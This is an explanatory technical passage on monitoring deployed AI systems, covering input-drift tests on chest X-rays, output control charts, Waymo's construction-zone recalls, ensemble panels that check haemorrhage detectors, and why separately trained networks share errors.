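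Small reading errors have a large effect because haemorrhages are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have one and the detector finds 45. If the language model wrongly reads a haemorrhage into 1% of the other 950 reports, it adds about 10 false cases, and the detector will have flagged almost none of them. The detector's sensitivity then appears to be 75% instead of 90%. If the error rate stays constant, the hospital can still see a trend. But a new report template could change the error rate and trigger an alarm even if the detector works as well as before, so a person should read the disputed cases before anyone withdraws it.

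### Changes in the images

Testing for drift in the inputs does not require the right answers. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined whether such tests detect changes that accuracy figures do not show. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, and a network that checks for 14 conditions. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the X-rays changed abruptly. A previously uncommon pattern of shadows became frequent, and fewer people came in with other illnesses.

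Their most sensitive test works as follows:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images, reduces each X-ray to 512 numbers. The test combines these with the diagnostic network's 14 outputs.
2. Software measures how far apart the X-rays from an earlier period and a recent period lie, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy.
3. It shuffles the X-rays between the two groups many times and measures the distance again after each shuffle.
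4. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the test raises an alarm.

The test detected both the start and the end of the first COVID-19 wave, though with a delay. The network's accuracy score, its AUROC averaged over the conditions, hardly changed. The AUROC for a condition is the probability that the network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The scores for individual conditions responded more to artificial changes in the patient population, but they were noisy. An overall accuracy score is therefore a poor way to detect changes in the images.

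The accuracy figure in this study is open to doubt, so it isn't enough reason for a hospital to ignore the images. The correct answers used to score the network came from software that read the radiology reports, and a new disease can change how radiologists write. The network also had no category for COVID-19, so its score on 14 older conditions could not show how it handled the new one.

Kore and colleagues add that drift can make a hospital's checks out of date. In a simplified version of their example, a tool's alerts are wrong 8% of the time for men and 20% for women. The hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month, to match its mix of patients, and measures an error rate of 9.2%. If the proportions then reverse, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check will still give 9.2% until someone changes the sample.

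Input tests also need a lot of data. With 500 X-rays in each group, the test never detected an artificial increase in male patients. With 4,000, it detected the increase only after the researchers had replaced 40% of the recent group with men. The dataset grew by about 920 X-rays a week, so collecting 4,000 would take more than four weeks. The test also detected some changes more easily than others. It was triggered when the researchers replaced 5% of the group with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when they used patients over 65.

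A monitor can also make the opposite error and raise an alarm about a harmless change. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), Badea, Rotaru and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness. A test on the network's internal description of each image raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, and a test on its outputs did so for 52%. The researchers then changed the internal description only in directions that the network's last layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. The test on the internal description raised an alarm all six times, and the test on the outputs never did.

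In the main experiment, the average change in the output probabilities was the best indicator of how much less accurate those probabilities became. The internal description was a better indicator of whether the network had become worse at ranking patients. Neither network met the researchers' quality standard on the unaltered images, so these comparisons may not hold for a better network. The result with unchanged outputs is more certain because it follows mathematically from the structure of the last layer. An alarm about the inputs is a good reason to measure accuracy again, but it is not evidence that accuracy has fallen.

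### Changes in the outputs

An AI tool's outputs are the easiest signal to collect, since the hospital already has them. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tracked the outputs of two commercial chest X-ray tools with CUSUM charts. For each finding, such as fluid around the lungs, a statistical model used the patient's age and sex to predict how likely the AI was to report it. The chart compared this prediction with what the AI reported.

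The researchers designed the charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. With the standard formula for a doubling, a positive result adds 0.60 to the score if its expected probability was 10%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. This adjustment, which corrects only for age and sex, prevents an influx of older patients from triggering an alarm just because older patients have more disease.

To set the limits, they simulated 5,000 runs in which nothing changed and chose a limit that about 5% of the runs crossed. Each chart therefore has about a 5% chance of a false alarm over a period as long as one simulated run. A hospital that tracks ten findings in both directions has 20 charts, so it should expect about one false alarm in that time.

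Most findings were stable for both tools. The study used old X-rays and did not introduce a fault, so it shows that the monitor can run in a hospital but not that it would catch a failing tool. It has output results from only one of its two hospital trusts, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late.

Output charts are poor at detecting a rise in missed cases. Suppose the haemorrhage tool from the earlier example wrongly flags 1% of healthy scans. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the share of scans it flags drops from 5.45% to 4.95%. Detecting such a small change takes about 12,400 scans, or nearly five years at the average hospital. A fall in prevalence from 5% to 4.4% would produce about the same drop. These charts are more useful for detecting large changes, such as a software update that doubles the number of flags.

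Luis and colleagues also asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the AI's results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, and they suggest the rise reflects growing automation bias. The readers may instead have learned when the AI was right. The study can't separate the two explanations because it did not measure whether the readers were correct. If the cause is automation bias, reports written by such readers would become less useful for checking the AI over time.

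### Waymo's construction zones

Companies that run fleets of cars can count incidents. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of how it recognised the problem.

On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a construction zone. Five more cars did something similar on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing all six events the next day, and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June.

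The company reacted within a day to both groups of incidents, but it took nine days to begin reviewing the first incident. A single incident may be a fluke, and a control chart would not have been quicker. If a fleet normally had one such incident a month (an invented rate), it would have three or more in about 8% of months and four or more in about 2%, so a chart with a 5% false-alarm limit would not signal until the fourth. When an incident could kill a road worker, the company should investigate the first one without waiting for a pattern, although this would not have kept the first car out of the construction zone.

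These calculations also assume that incidents are independent, but cars in a fleet run the same software, so several can make the same mistake on the same day. The number of known incidents caused by a fault can rise from one to six before anyone meets to discuss it.

Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better and to give them more weight relative to other hazards. Its cars returned to freeways on 25 June. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California barred Waymo from freeways from 11 November because of "recurring incursions", according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued a new recall covering 4,488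 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix, and its only remedy was to shrink the cars' operating domain by keeping them off freeways.

The June update may have helped, even though the number of incidents fell only slightly, from 13 in the spring to 11 in the autumn. Judging its effect would require the number of construction zones the cars passed in each period, which the recall reports do not include.

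An earlier case shows that tracking the rate of an error can help engineers find its cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its stop arm was still extended. The first known event was on 22 September 2025. In October, engineers investigating a rise in the rate of cars passing school buses traced this behaviour to a software release that had reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The whole fleet had the correction by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event.

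That correction may not have been enough either. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether it failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the correction.

Companies therefore need to keep counting incidents after a repair for long enough to tell whether it worked. If an unrepaired fleet would average one incident a week, it still has a 5% chance of going three weeks without any. In that case, a company should wait for at least three weeks without an incident before concluding that the repair worked, and longer if incidents tend to come in groups.

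## Checking each image with several networks

A panel of several networks can check each scan as it is read, using agreement between the networks in place of the correct answer. A control chart may take months to show that a haemorrhage detector has begun to miss more bleeds.

### How to set up a panel

1. Engineers collect inputs with known right answers for the task that the primary network does.
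2. They train several networks on these inputs, preferably with different designs or different data, so that the networks do not all err in the same places.
3. In use, every panel network processes the same input as the primary network.
4. Software measures how closely each panel network's output matches the primary network's.
5. The engineers use further labelled inputs to find out how often the primary network is right at each level of agreement, and set thresholds.
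6. They attach an action to each level, such as relying on the result, checking it or ignoring it.

If the outputs are simple labels and the panel has N networks, the agreement on input x is

a(x) = (number of panel networks whose label equals the primary network's) / N

and the monitor raises an alarm when a(x) is at or below a threshold. With five networks, a(x) can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, so the engineers have few thresholds to choose from.

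The monitor leaves the primary network's answer unchanged and decides only whether someone should rely on it, because a disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong but not which one. If the networks voted instead, the majority's answer would replace the primary network's.

A developer can build a panel by training several copies of its own network from different random starting points, a method called a deep ensemble. It can then compare the copies' probabilities or internal calculations as well as their answers. A hospital that has bought a closed product receives only the product's answers, so it needs an outside panel of networks that someone else trained for the same task. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, point out that nearly all earlier ways of estimating a network's confidence need access to its training data or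 internal workings, which makes them largely impractical for commercial products.

Running the same network twice takes fewer resources but works poorly. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) examined models that find objects in pictures and click on items on a computer screen. When a model clicked in the wrong place, a second run of the same model repeated the error 64% to 83% of the time, so comparing the two runs could have exposed at most 17% to 36% of the errors. A different model detected errors better because it was only partly prone to the same ones.

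### Matching boxes and outlines

Two labels either match or they do not. A network that looks for pedestrians draws a box around each one, and two networks rarely draw exactly the same box. Engineers therefore measure the overlap, called intersection over union or IoU:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

Two boxes match if they have the same label and their IoU is above a threshold, often 0.5. Suppose two networks each draw a box 100 pixels wide around a pedestrian, with one box 20 pixels to the right of the other. The IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, so the boxes match. If the pedestrian is further away and the boxes are only 40 pixels wide, the same shift gives 20/60, or 0.33. The software then reports a disagreement even though both networks found the person.

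The networks may also agree about some objects in an image and not others. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three ways to combine the matched boxes: the same OR and AND rules that a car can use for its camera and radar, and a rule that keeps the boxes that at least half of the networks drew. In one example, two networks process a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detect the person, one detects the bicycle and neither detects the dog. The combined system gets one or two of the three objects right, depending on the rule, and no rule can recover the dog. Similarly, a monitor that checks for disagreement can raise an alarm about the bicycle but not about the dog.

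Which network draws a box also suggests what kind of error the primary network may have made. If a panel network draws a box where the primary network has none, the primary network may have missed an object. If only the primary network draws a box, it may have reported an object that is not there.

In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023) tested how well a second network catches each kind of error. They ran three designs of person detector on 11,691 photographs and monitored each detector with another of the same design. The second detector flagged only 3% to 20% of the photographs in which the first had missed someone. The researchers then replaced the second detector with a network trained to find heads, hands, legs and other body parts. The monitor now raised an alarm if a body part did not belong to any detected person, and it flagged 40% to 44%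 of the photographs in which someone had been missed.

The body-part network also gave more false alarms. For one of the designs, it wrongly flagged about 6% of the photographs in which the primary network had missed nobody, compared with 0.7% for the second person detector. It was also worse at catching cases where the primary network detected people who were not there, flagging 9% to 21% of the photographs with such an error, while the second person detector flagged 19% to 37%. The detectors in this study were weak, and the primary network missed someone in roughly 30% of the photographs, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a modern car would perform. But the results suggest that a network trained on a related task can be a better check for missed people than one trained on the same task.

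In medical imaging, networks often outline a region such as a tumour. The usual measure of agreement is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (area inside both outlines) / (area of the first + area of the second)

If two outlines each contain 1,000 pixels and share 800 of them, the score is 0.8. Five networks give ten pairs of outlines, and software can average the pairs' scores and raise an alarm when the average is low. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) compared many methods on several sets of three-dimensional scans and found that this average was consistently the best signal of a bad outline. The average measures agreement within an ensemble, so for a closed product the hospital would instead compare each panel network's outline with the product's.

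### Robot movements that differ but are both right

When networks check a brain scan for a haemorrhage, only one answer is correct, but some tasks have several correct outputs. A robot arm, for example, can reach past an obstacle on the left or the right. If the primary network chooses the left and a panel network the right, their outputs differ greatly although neither is wrong.

If each network picks a side at random, with equal chances, all five panel networks will choose the same side as the primary network in only one of 32 attempts on average. A monitor that required full agreement would raise an alarm on the other 31, even if every network was working perfectly.

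In *Making two action heads agree*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the disagreement is harmless in this way. Their simulated robot had two output branches that predicted the same movement, one as joint angles and one as hand positions. In the simpler of two simulations, the predictions were 18 to 24 mm apart on average when both branches chose the same side of the obstacle, and 151 to 160 mm apart when they chose different sides. Across both simulations, different but valid routes accounted for 81% to 90% of the total disagreement. In ensembles of separately trained networks, such routes accounted for 92% to 95%.

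The harm was smaller in a standard set of robot tasks. A monitor based on the two branches raised false alarms on 9.75% of steps where more than one movement was reasonable and on 8.19% of other steps. This probably understates the problem for robots that do vary their movements, because the branches in this test nearly always chose the same route. The researchers had set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on five other tasks, so a threshold chosen on one set of tasks may not suit another.

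Averaging the networks' outputs does not solve the problem, because the average of a route to the left of an obstacle and a route to the right goes straight into it. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which averaging two grasps from opposite sides produces a collision.

A more promising method compares the networks while they are still working out the movement. Many robot networks start with random numbers and turn them into a movement over a series of small steps. At each step, the network calculates a direction in which to change the numbers. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, train a small ensemble, give every member the same random starting numbers, and compare the directions that two members calculate from the same intermediate point. In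 simplified form, the score is

disagreement = average of [s / (1 − s)] × |v₁ − v₂|²

where v₁ and v₂ are the two directions and s rises from 0 at the start towards 1 at the end. The average covers all steps and all pairs of networks. The factor s / (1 − s) gives most weight to the late steps, when the choice between left and right has usually been settled and a remaining difference is more likely to be a real one.

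This method detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. When Sun and colleagues applied the same score to their own ensembles, valid alternative routes made up only 1% to 34% of the disagreement, instead of 92% to 95%. This result is good evidence for the idea because it comes from a different group and different networks. However, the method needs access to the inside of each network, so only a developer can use it.

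Complete agreement can be misleading as well. Two branches that have both learned to go left every time will never disagree, even where the left is blocked. Sun and colleagues therefore compare the observed rate of disagreement with the rate expected by chance. If one branch goes left with probability q and the other with probability p, and they choose independently, they will differ with probability

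q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)

If two networks each choose left half the time, they would disagree on 50% of images by chance, so an observed disagreement rate of 10% shows that their choices are not independent. If both always choose left, the expected and observed rates are both zero, and their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

Larger disagreements do not necessarily make a better alarm. Li and colleagues gave one robot network the same instruction in four different wordings and compared the resulting movements. Altering the camera image instead caused about four times as much disagreement, but over the first five decisions of each run, that disagreement predicted failure no better than chance. Disagreement between the wordings did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 80% of the failures, a monitor using the wordings would have raised a false alarm in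 about two thirds of the successful runs. Processing four wordings also took about three times as long as processing one, which is a serious drawback for a robot that must act several times a second.

Scoring such monitors on whole runs can make them look far better than they are. In both of these studies, failed runs continued until a time limit while successful ones ended early, so counting steps separated failures from successes almost perfectly. Two of Li and colleagues' signals had an AUROC of 1.000 over entire runs, but 0.539 and 0.629 over the first five decisions of the same runs, neither clearly better than chance.

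### Stanford's panel for brain scans

Fang and colleagues at Stanford University ran the most detailed test of an outside panel in their study of haemorrhage detectors. Their Ensembled Monitoring Model has five networks, each of which classifies a head CT scan as showing a haemorrhage or not. The researchers trained the networks on 18,370 scans from a public collection released for a 2019 competition, and tested the panel on 2,919 scans from their own institution.

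They used the panel to monitor two detectors. One was a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The other was an open-source program that had come second in the competition. They retrained the open-source program on half of the public collection and the panel on the other half, so that the two had no training scans in common. They could not ensure this for the commercial product, because its vendor does not disclose what data it was trained on.

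The detailed figures below come from the study's May 2025 preprint. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study that October. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* and Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* give the same main results.

| Commercial product | Reported a haemorrhage | Reported none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
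| Right, all five networks agreed | 632 | 847 | 1,479 |
| Right, at least one disagreed | 151 | 697 | 848 |
| Wrong, at least one disagreed | 39 | 415 | 454 |
| Wrong, all five networks agreed | 21 | 117 | 138 |

The product made 592 errors, and all five panel networks made the same error in 138 (23%) of those cases. All five missed 117 (22%) of the 532 haemorrhages that the product missed. They also all produced 21 (35%) of its 60 false positives, though with so few false positives the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 48%.

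Stanford Medicine describes the same result as a failure to detect the product's errors in only 4% of cases. That figure, more exactly 4.7%, is the 138 undetected errors as a share of all 2,919 scans, most of which the product got right. It measures residual hazard, so a radiologist who wants to know how well the panel catches errors needs the 23% figure instead.

Most of the errors that the panel's networks shared involved very small haemorrhages, or harmless features that closely resembled them, such as calcium deposits. In a separate analysis of 281 scans, haemorrhage size was the strongest predictor of full agreement on scans that contained a haemorrhage. The panel therefore gives the most assurance about obvious haemorrhages, where radiologists need the least help.

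### Which disagreements raise an alarm

The figures above treat any disagreement as an alarm. The panel caught 77% of the product's errors this way, but it also raised an alarm on 848 of the 2,327 correct results (36%). A radiologist would have had to recheck 1,302 of the 2,919 scans.

Fang and colleagues wanted fewer alarms, so they sorted the results into three levels. They measured how accurate the product was at each level of agreement, then chose the thresholds with advice from radiologists.

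| Confidence in the product's result | Networks agreeing with a positive result | Networks agreeing with a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 5 | 5 |
| Similar | 3 or 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Decreased | 0 to 2 | 0 |

According to Carey, the radiologist sees the level as green, yellow or red. Only red, the lowest level, calls for a more careful review. A negative result is marked red only if all five networks report a haemorrhage, so the radiologist gets no red flag when the product misses a haemorrhage that only four of the networks find.

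Many errors therefore went unflagged even though the panel disagreed. The preprint does not state how many, but it is possible to work this out from the accuracy gains it reports. The researchers assumed that radiologists correct every error with a red flag, so

relative gain in accuracy = errors corrected / results that were already right

The reported gain for negative results at a prevalence of 30% is 3.4%. In 1,000 such scans, the product would correctly clear about 674 patients and miss about 121 haemorrhages. A 3.4% gain means the red flags led to about 23 corrections, or about 19% of the missed haemorrhages. By the same calculation, they caught about 32% of the false positives. The gains reported for the other prevalences give almost the same shares.

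| Rule for raising an alarm, on the 2,919 test scans | Errors caught | Correct results flagged | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one network disagrees | 77% | 36% | 35% |
| Red flag | about 20% | about 3% | about 65% |

About 470 of the 592 errors thus received no red flag, more than three times the 138 on which the panel agreed unanimously with the product. The panel may have found something wrong even when the result is yellow, and a hospital should explain this to its radiologists. Yellow was by far the most common colour for missed haemorrhages.

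The preprint describes no separate set of scans for choosing the thresholds. If the researchers chose them on the same scans they used to measure the gains, the results will be somewhat better than another hospital should expect.

### What changes when haemorrhages are rare

About 45% of the test scans showed a haemorrhage, far more than in most hospital departments. To estimate how the panel would perform elsewhere, one can keep the results for patients with and without a haemorrhage and change the proportions. If p is the prevalence, the share of unanimous negative results that are wrong is

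p × m / [p × m + (1 − p) × c]

where m is the share of haemorrhages that the product and all five networks miss (117 of 1,315, or 8.9%) and c is the share of healthy scans that they all clear (847 of 1,604, or 52.8%). In the test set, 12% of unanimous negatives were wrong. At a prevalence of 5%, about 0.9% would be. Without the panel, 2.2% of the product's negative results would be wrong, so full agreement reduces the risk by more than half.

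Only 3% of the unanimous positive results in the test set were wrong, but at a prevalence of 5% about 34% would be. That is still lower than the 54% error rate for all of the product's positive results, so the label "increased confidence" is accurate. But a radiologist who took green to mean "almost certainly a bleed" would be wrong about a third of the time.

These estimates assume that the haemorrhages in a low-prevalence department are as easy to find as those in the test set. They could be smaller and subtler, in which case the panel would miss more of them.

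Fang and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment to compare the accuracy gained with the false alarms. Their false-alarm rates appear to be shares of all scans, because they fit the counts at all three prevalences only if read that way. Each gain is a relative increase in the accuracy of only the positive or only the negative results. The two are easier to compare as numbers of scans.

| Product's result | Prevalence | Reported accuracy gain | Reported false-alarm rate | Errors flagged per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans |
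|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| Positive | 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 4.5 |
| Positive | 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1.4 |
| Negative | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| Negative | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
| Negative | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

The 38% gain is the most widely reported result, but it corresponds to only about 11 corrected false positives per 1,000 scans. The percentage is large because few of the product's positive results are correct to begin with at that prevalence. About eight of every nine red flags on positive results are correct there, compared with about half at a prevalence of 30%.

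A false alarm about a positive result can also do more harm than the term suggests, because the product has correctly detected a haemorrhage and the panel's warning gives the radiologist reason to doubt it.

For negative results, Fang and colleagues concluded that the panel is worthwhile at a prevalence of 30% but that at 15% and 5% the false alarms outweigh the gain. This seems too pessimistic. At 5%, between one in four and one in five red flags on a negative result would mark a missed haemorrhage, and a false alarm only requires the radiologist to look more closely at a scan they have to read anyway. Comparing 1.4% directly with 0.41% gives a missed bleed no more weight than an unnecessary check. The alarm would be less useful if radiologists usually found these haemorrhages without help, which the study did not test.

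Raising an alarm at any disagreement would be hard to justify at this prevalence. It would catch about 16 of the 20 missed haemorrhages per 1,000 scans but also raise about 413 false alarms, so only one alarm in 27 would be real.

All of these gains are upper limits, because radiologists would have to correct every flagged error to achieve them. In the mammography experiments, radiologists often kept a wrong answer, and some changed right answers to wrong ones. If they corrected only half of the flagged errors, each gain would be half as large, before subtracting any new mistakes. The software assigned the label "increased" to more than half of the cases, which Stanford Medicine describes as the panel increasing clinicians' confidence. The study did not measure how clinicians reacted to the label.

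The preprint is also inconsistent about which departments these prevalences represent. It describes 30% as close to the figure for emergency patients, 15% for inpatients and 5% for outpatients. But in the hospital's own count of 8,935 scans, haemorrhages appeared in 34.8% of inpatient scans, 9.1% of outpatient scans and 6.5% of emergency scans. If the count is right, the emergency department belongs near the bottom of the table, where most alarms about negative results are false. A hospital should measure its own prevalence before it chooses thresholds.

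### Panel size, training data and patient groups

Fang and colleagues also tested panels of one to five networks. They used two measures of how well each panel detected the commercial product's errors across all thresholds. One stopped improving at about four networks, while the other was still rising at five. They recommend starting with four or five, but they did not test more, so a larger panel might do better. A hospital that adds networks would have to set its thresholds again, because six networks agree unanimously less often than five.

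More training scans generally helped, but sources differ on when the benefit began to level off. The preprint reports that this happened after about 10,000 scans. The later policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues gives roughly a quarter of the collection, or about 4,600 scans, and Carey gives the same figure.

The best network size depended on the amount of training data. Large networks trained on 918 scans generally made the worst panel, but small networks trained on the same scans did best at a prevalence of 5%, ahead of large networks trained on all 18,370. The researchers suggest that the large networks had adapted too closely to the training collection, where 41% of scans showed a haemorrhage. They did not test this explanation directly, but it is a reason to test a panel at the prevalence where it will be used.

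Even a few thousand labelled scans can be expensive, and a hospital needs a new set for every condition it wants to monitor. The public haemorrhage collection is an exception, but its licence allows only academic and non-commercial use, so a company wanting to sell such a panel would need other data. Fang and colleagues suggest using language models to extract the answers from existing radiology reports, but the panel would then also be trained on the reports' errors.

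They would like policymakers to consider making vendors responsible for monitoring, perhaps with an independent body to oversee them. Vendors have the data and the money. But if a vendor trained the panel on the same scans as its product, the two would be more likely to make the same errors, so the overseer should ask what data each was trained on.

The policy brief also reports that the panel's performance differed by gender, age and race. It gives no figures, but suggests that some groups were too rare in the training data or that the training and test patients differed. The same level of agreement may therefore be less reliable for some patients. Measuring the difference would take a larger study, because a group that made up a tenth of the patients would account for only about 53 of the 532 missed haemorrhages. An estimate that the panel unanimously missed 22% of those 53 would have a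 margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

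## Why several networks can make the same mistake

A panel can expose an error only if at least one of its networks avoids making it. In the brain-scan study, all five networks repeated the same 23% of the commercial product's errors. If the networks erred independently, all five would almost never be wrong about the same image. Statisticians measure the overlap between networks' errors as a correlation.

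### The joint error of two networks

Suppose two networks are each wrong on a share p of inputs. The correlation r between their errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both networks always err on the same inputs. From the definition of correlation,

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 1% and r = 0.6, the two terms are 0.01% and 0.594%. Both networks are therefore wrong on about 0.6% of inputs, roughly 60 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were unrelated.

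The second term dominates unless r is very small. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, point out that r must be about as small as p before two networks give protection comparable to that of independent ones. More accurate networks do not remove the problem. If p falls to 0.1% and r stays at 0.6, the joint error is 0.06%, 600 times what it would be if the networks were independent.

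The same formula shows how well one network can monitor another. In a yes-or-no task, two wrong answers are always identical, so an alarm on disagreement catches an error only when the second network is right. The coverage is then (1 − r)(1 − p). With p = 1%:

| Error correlation r | Both wrong (residual hazard) | Coverage | False alarms, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99% | 0.99% |
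| 0.1 | 0.11% | 89% | 0.89% |
| 0.25 | 0.26% | 74% | 0.74% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 40% | 0.40% |
| 0.75 | 0.75% | 25% | 0.25% |

False alarms fall along with coverage, and half of the alarms are real at every value of r. A second network that shares most of the primary network's errors therefore raises few alarms, and its owner could easily take this as a sign that the primary network is accurate.

Different kinds of sensor have the same problem. In the earlier example, a camera missed 1% of obstacles and a radar missed 2%, so they would both miss the same obstacle in 0.02% of cases if their errors were unrelated. A correlation of only 0.1 between their errors raises that to about 0.16%, eight times as much.

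### Programs that separate people wrote

Software engineers met this problem before neural networks were common. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer compares the outputs and accepts the majority answer. Supporters of the method expected programs written separately to have unrelated errors.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and then the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together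 on 1,255 tests, while the paper's statistics imply that unrelated failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

The students were told not to discuss the work, and programs from one university shared failures with programs from the other. Some of the shared faults were ordinary misconceptions. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

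About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Something similar may happen with neural networks, because an error that remains after long training is more likely to come from a case that is difficult for other networks too.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Hatton partially replicated the experiment on a different problem and also found that failures were not independent. Hatton later showed that several versions can still be usefully more reliable than one, which Knight and Leveson had not denied. They objected to calculating a system's reliability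 as if its parts failed independently.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work does not make errors independent. Their argument applies to networks as well as programs. Let θ(x) be the share of all the networks that engineers might train for a task that would be wrong on input x. If someone picks two of these networks at random, the chance that both are wrong on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

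P(both wrong) = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average of θ. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the networks err together more often than chance predicts, even though neither influences the other.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails on 26% of tosses instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

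Setting the two formulas for the joint error equal gives r = variance of θ / [p(1 − p)]. The correlation r therefore measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs. For example, r is about 0.6 if one input in 60 causes an error in 60% of networks and the other inputs cause no errors.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe a larger group, and the invented example below supports them. In both cases, each network is wrong on 1% of inputs, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of about 0.6.

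| | Case A: 1.67% of inputs each fool 60% of networks | Case B: 0.6% of inputs fool every network, and other errors are random |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with one other network | 40% | 40% |
| Coverage with five other networks | 92% | 40% |
| False alarms with five, share of all inputs | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Adding four more networks turns a mediocre monitor into a good one in case A but adds only false alarms in case B. Stanford's panel of five falls between the two cases, catching 77% of the commercial product's errors when any disagreement counted as an alarm. Engineers therefore have to test a panel as a whole, because they cannot tell from results for pairs how much the next network will add.

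Majority voting is also less reliable when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the majority must fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if their failures were unrelated, but it takes 17 when inputs vary in difficulty as the paper assumes.

Deliberate differences can reduce the overlap. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that people develop by different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has θ_B, the joint error becomes

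P(both wrong) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is small or even negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are mostly easy for the other. This is the theoretical case for building a panel from networks that differ in important ways.

### Measuring the overlap in neural networks

Gottschalk and colleagues ran an early test of this on small image networks that either recognised handwritten letters or sorted small photographs into ten classes. They trained pairs of networks with the same or different training images, designs and methods of choosing the starting weights.

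| | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same training images | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Separate training images | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Changing the networks' design or starting method made almost no difference to the correlation. This is only weak evidence that design is unimportant, because the second design had just one more layer than the first. Training the networks on separate images reduced the correlation, but those networks were also less accurate, averaging about 90% instead of 91% on letters and 66% instead of 72% on photographs.

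The researchers also sorted the test images by how uncertain the two networks were. For the most different pairs, the correlation was about 0.25 among the most uncertain eighth of images and 0.99 or higher among the most confident eighth. The second figure is rough, since both networks probably make few errors on images where they are confident. But it suggests that a second network is least useful against confident errors, which the primary network's confidence score cannot reveal either.

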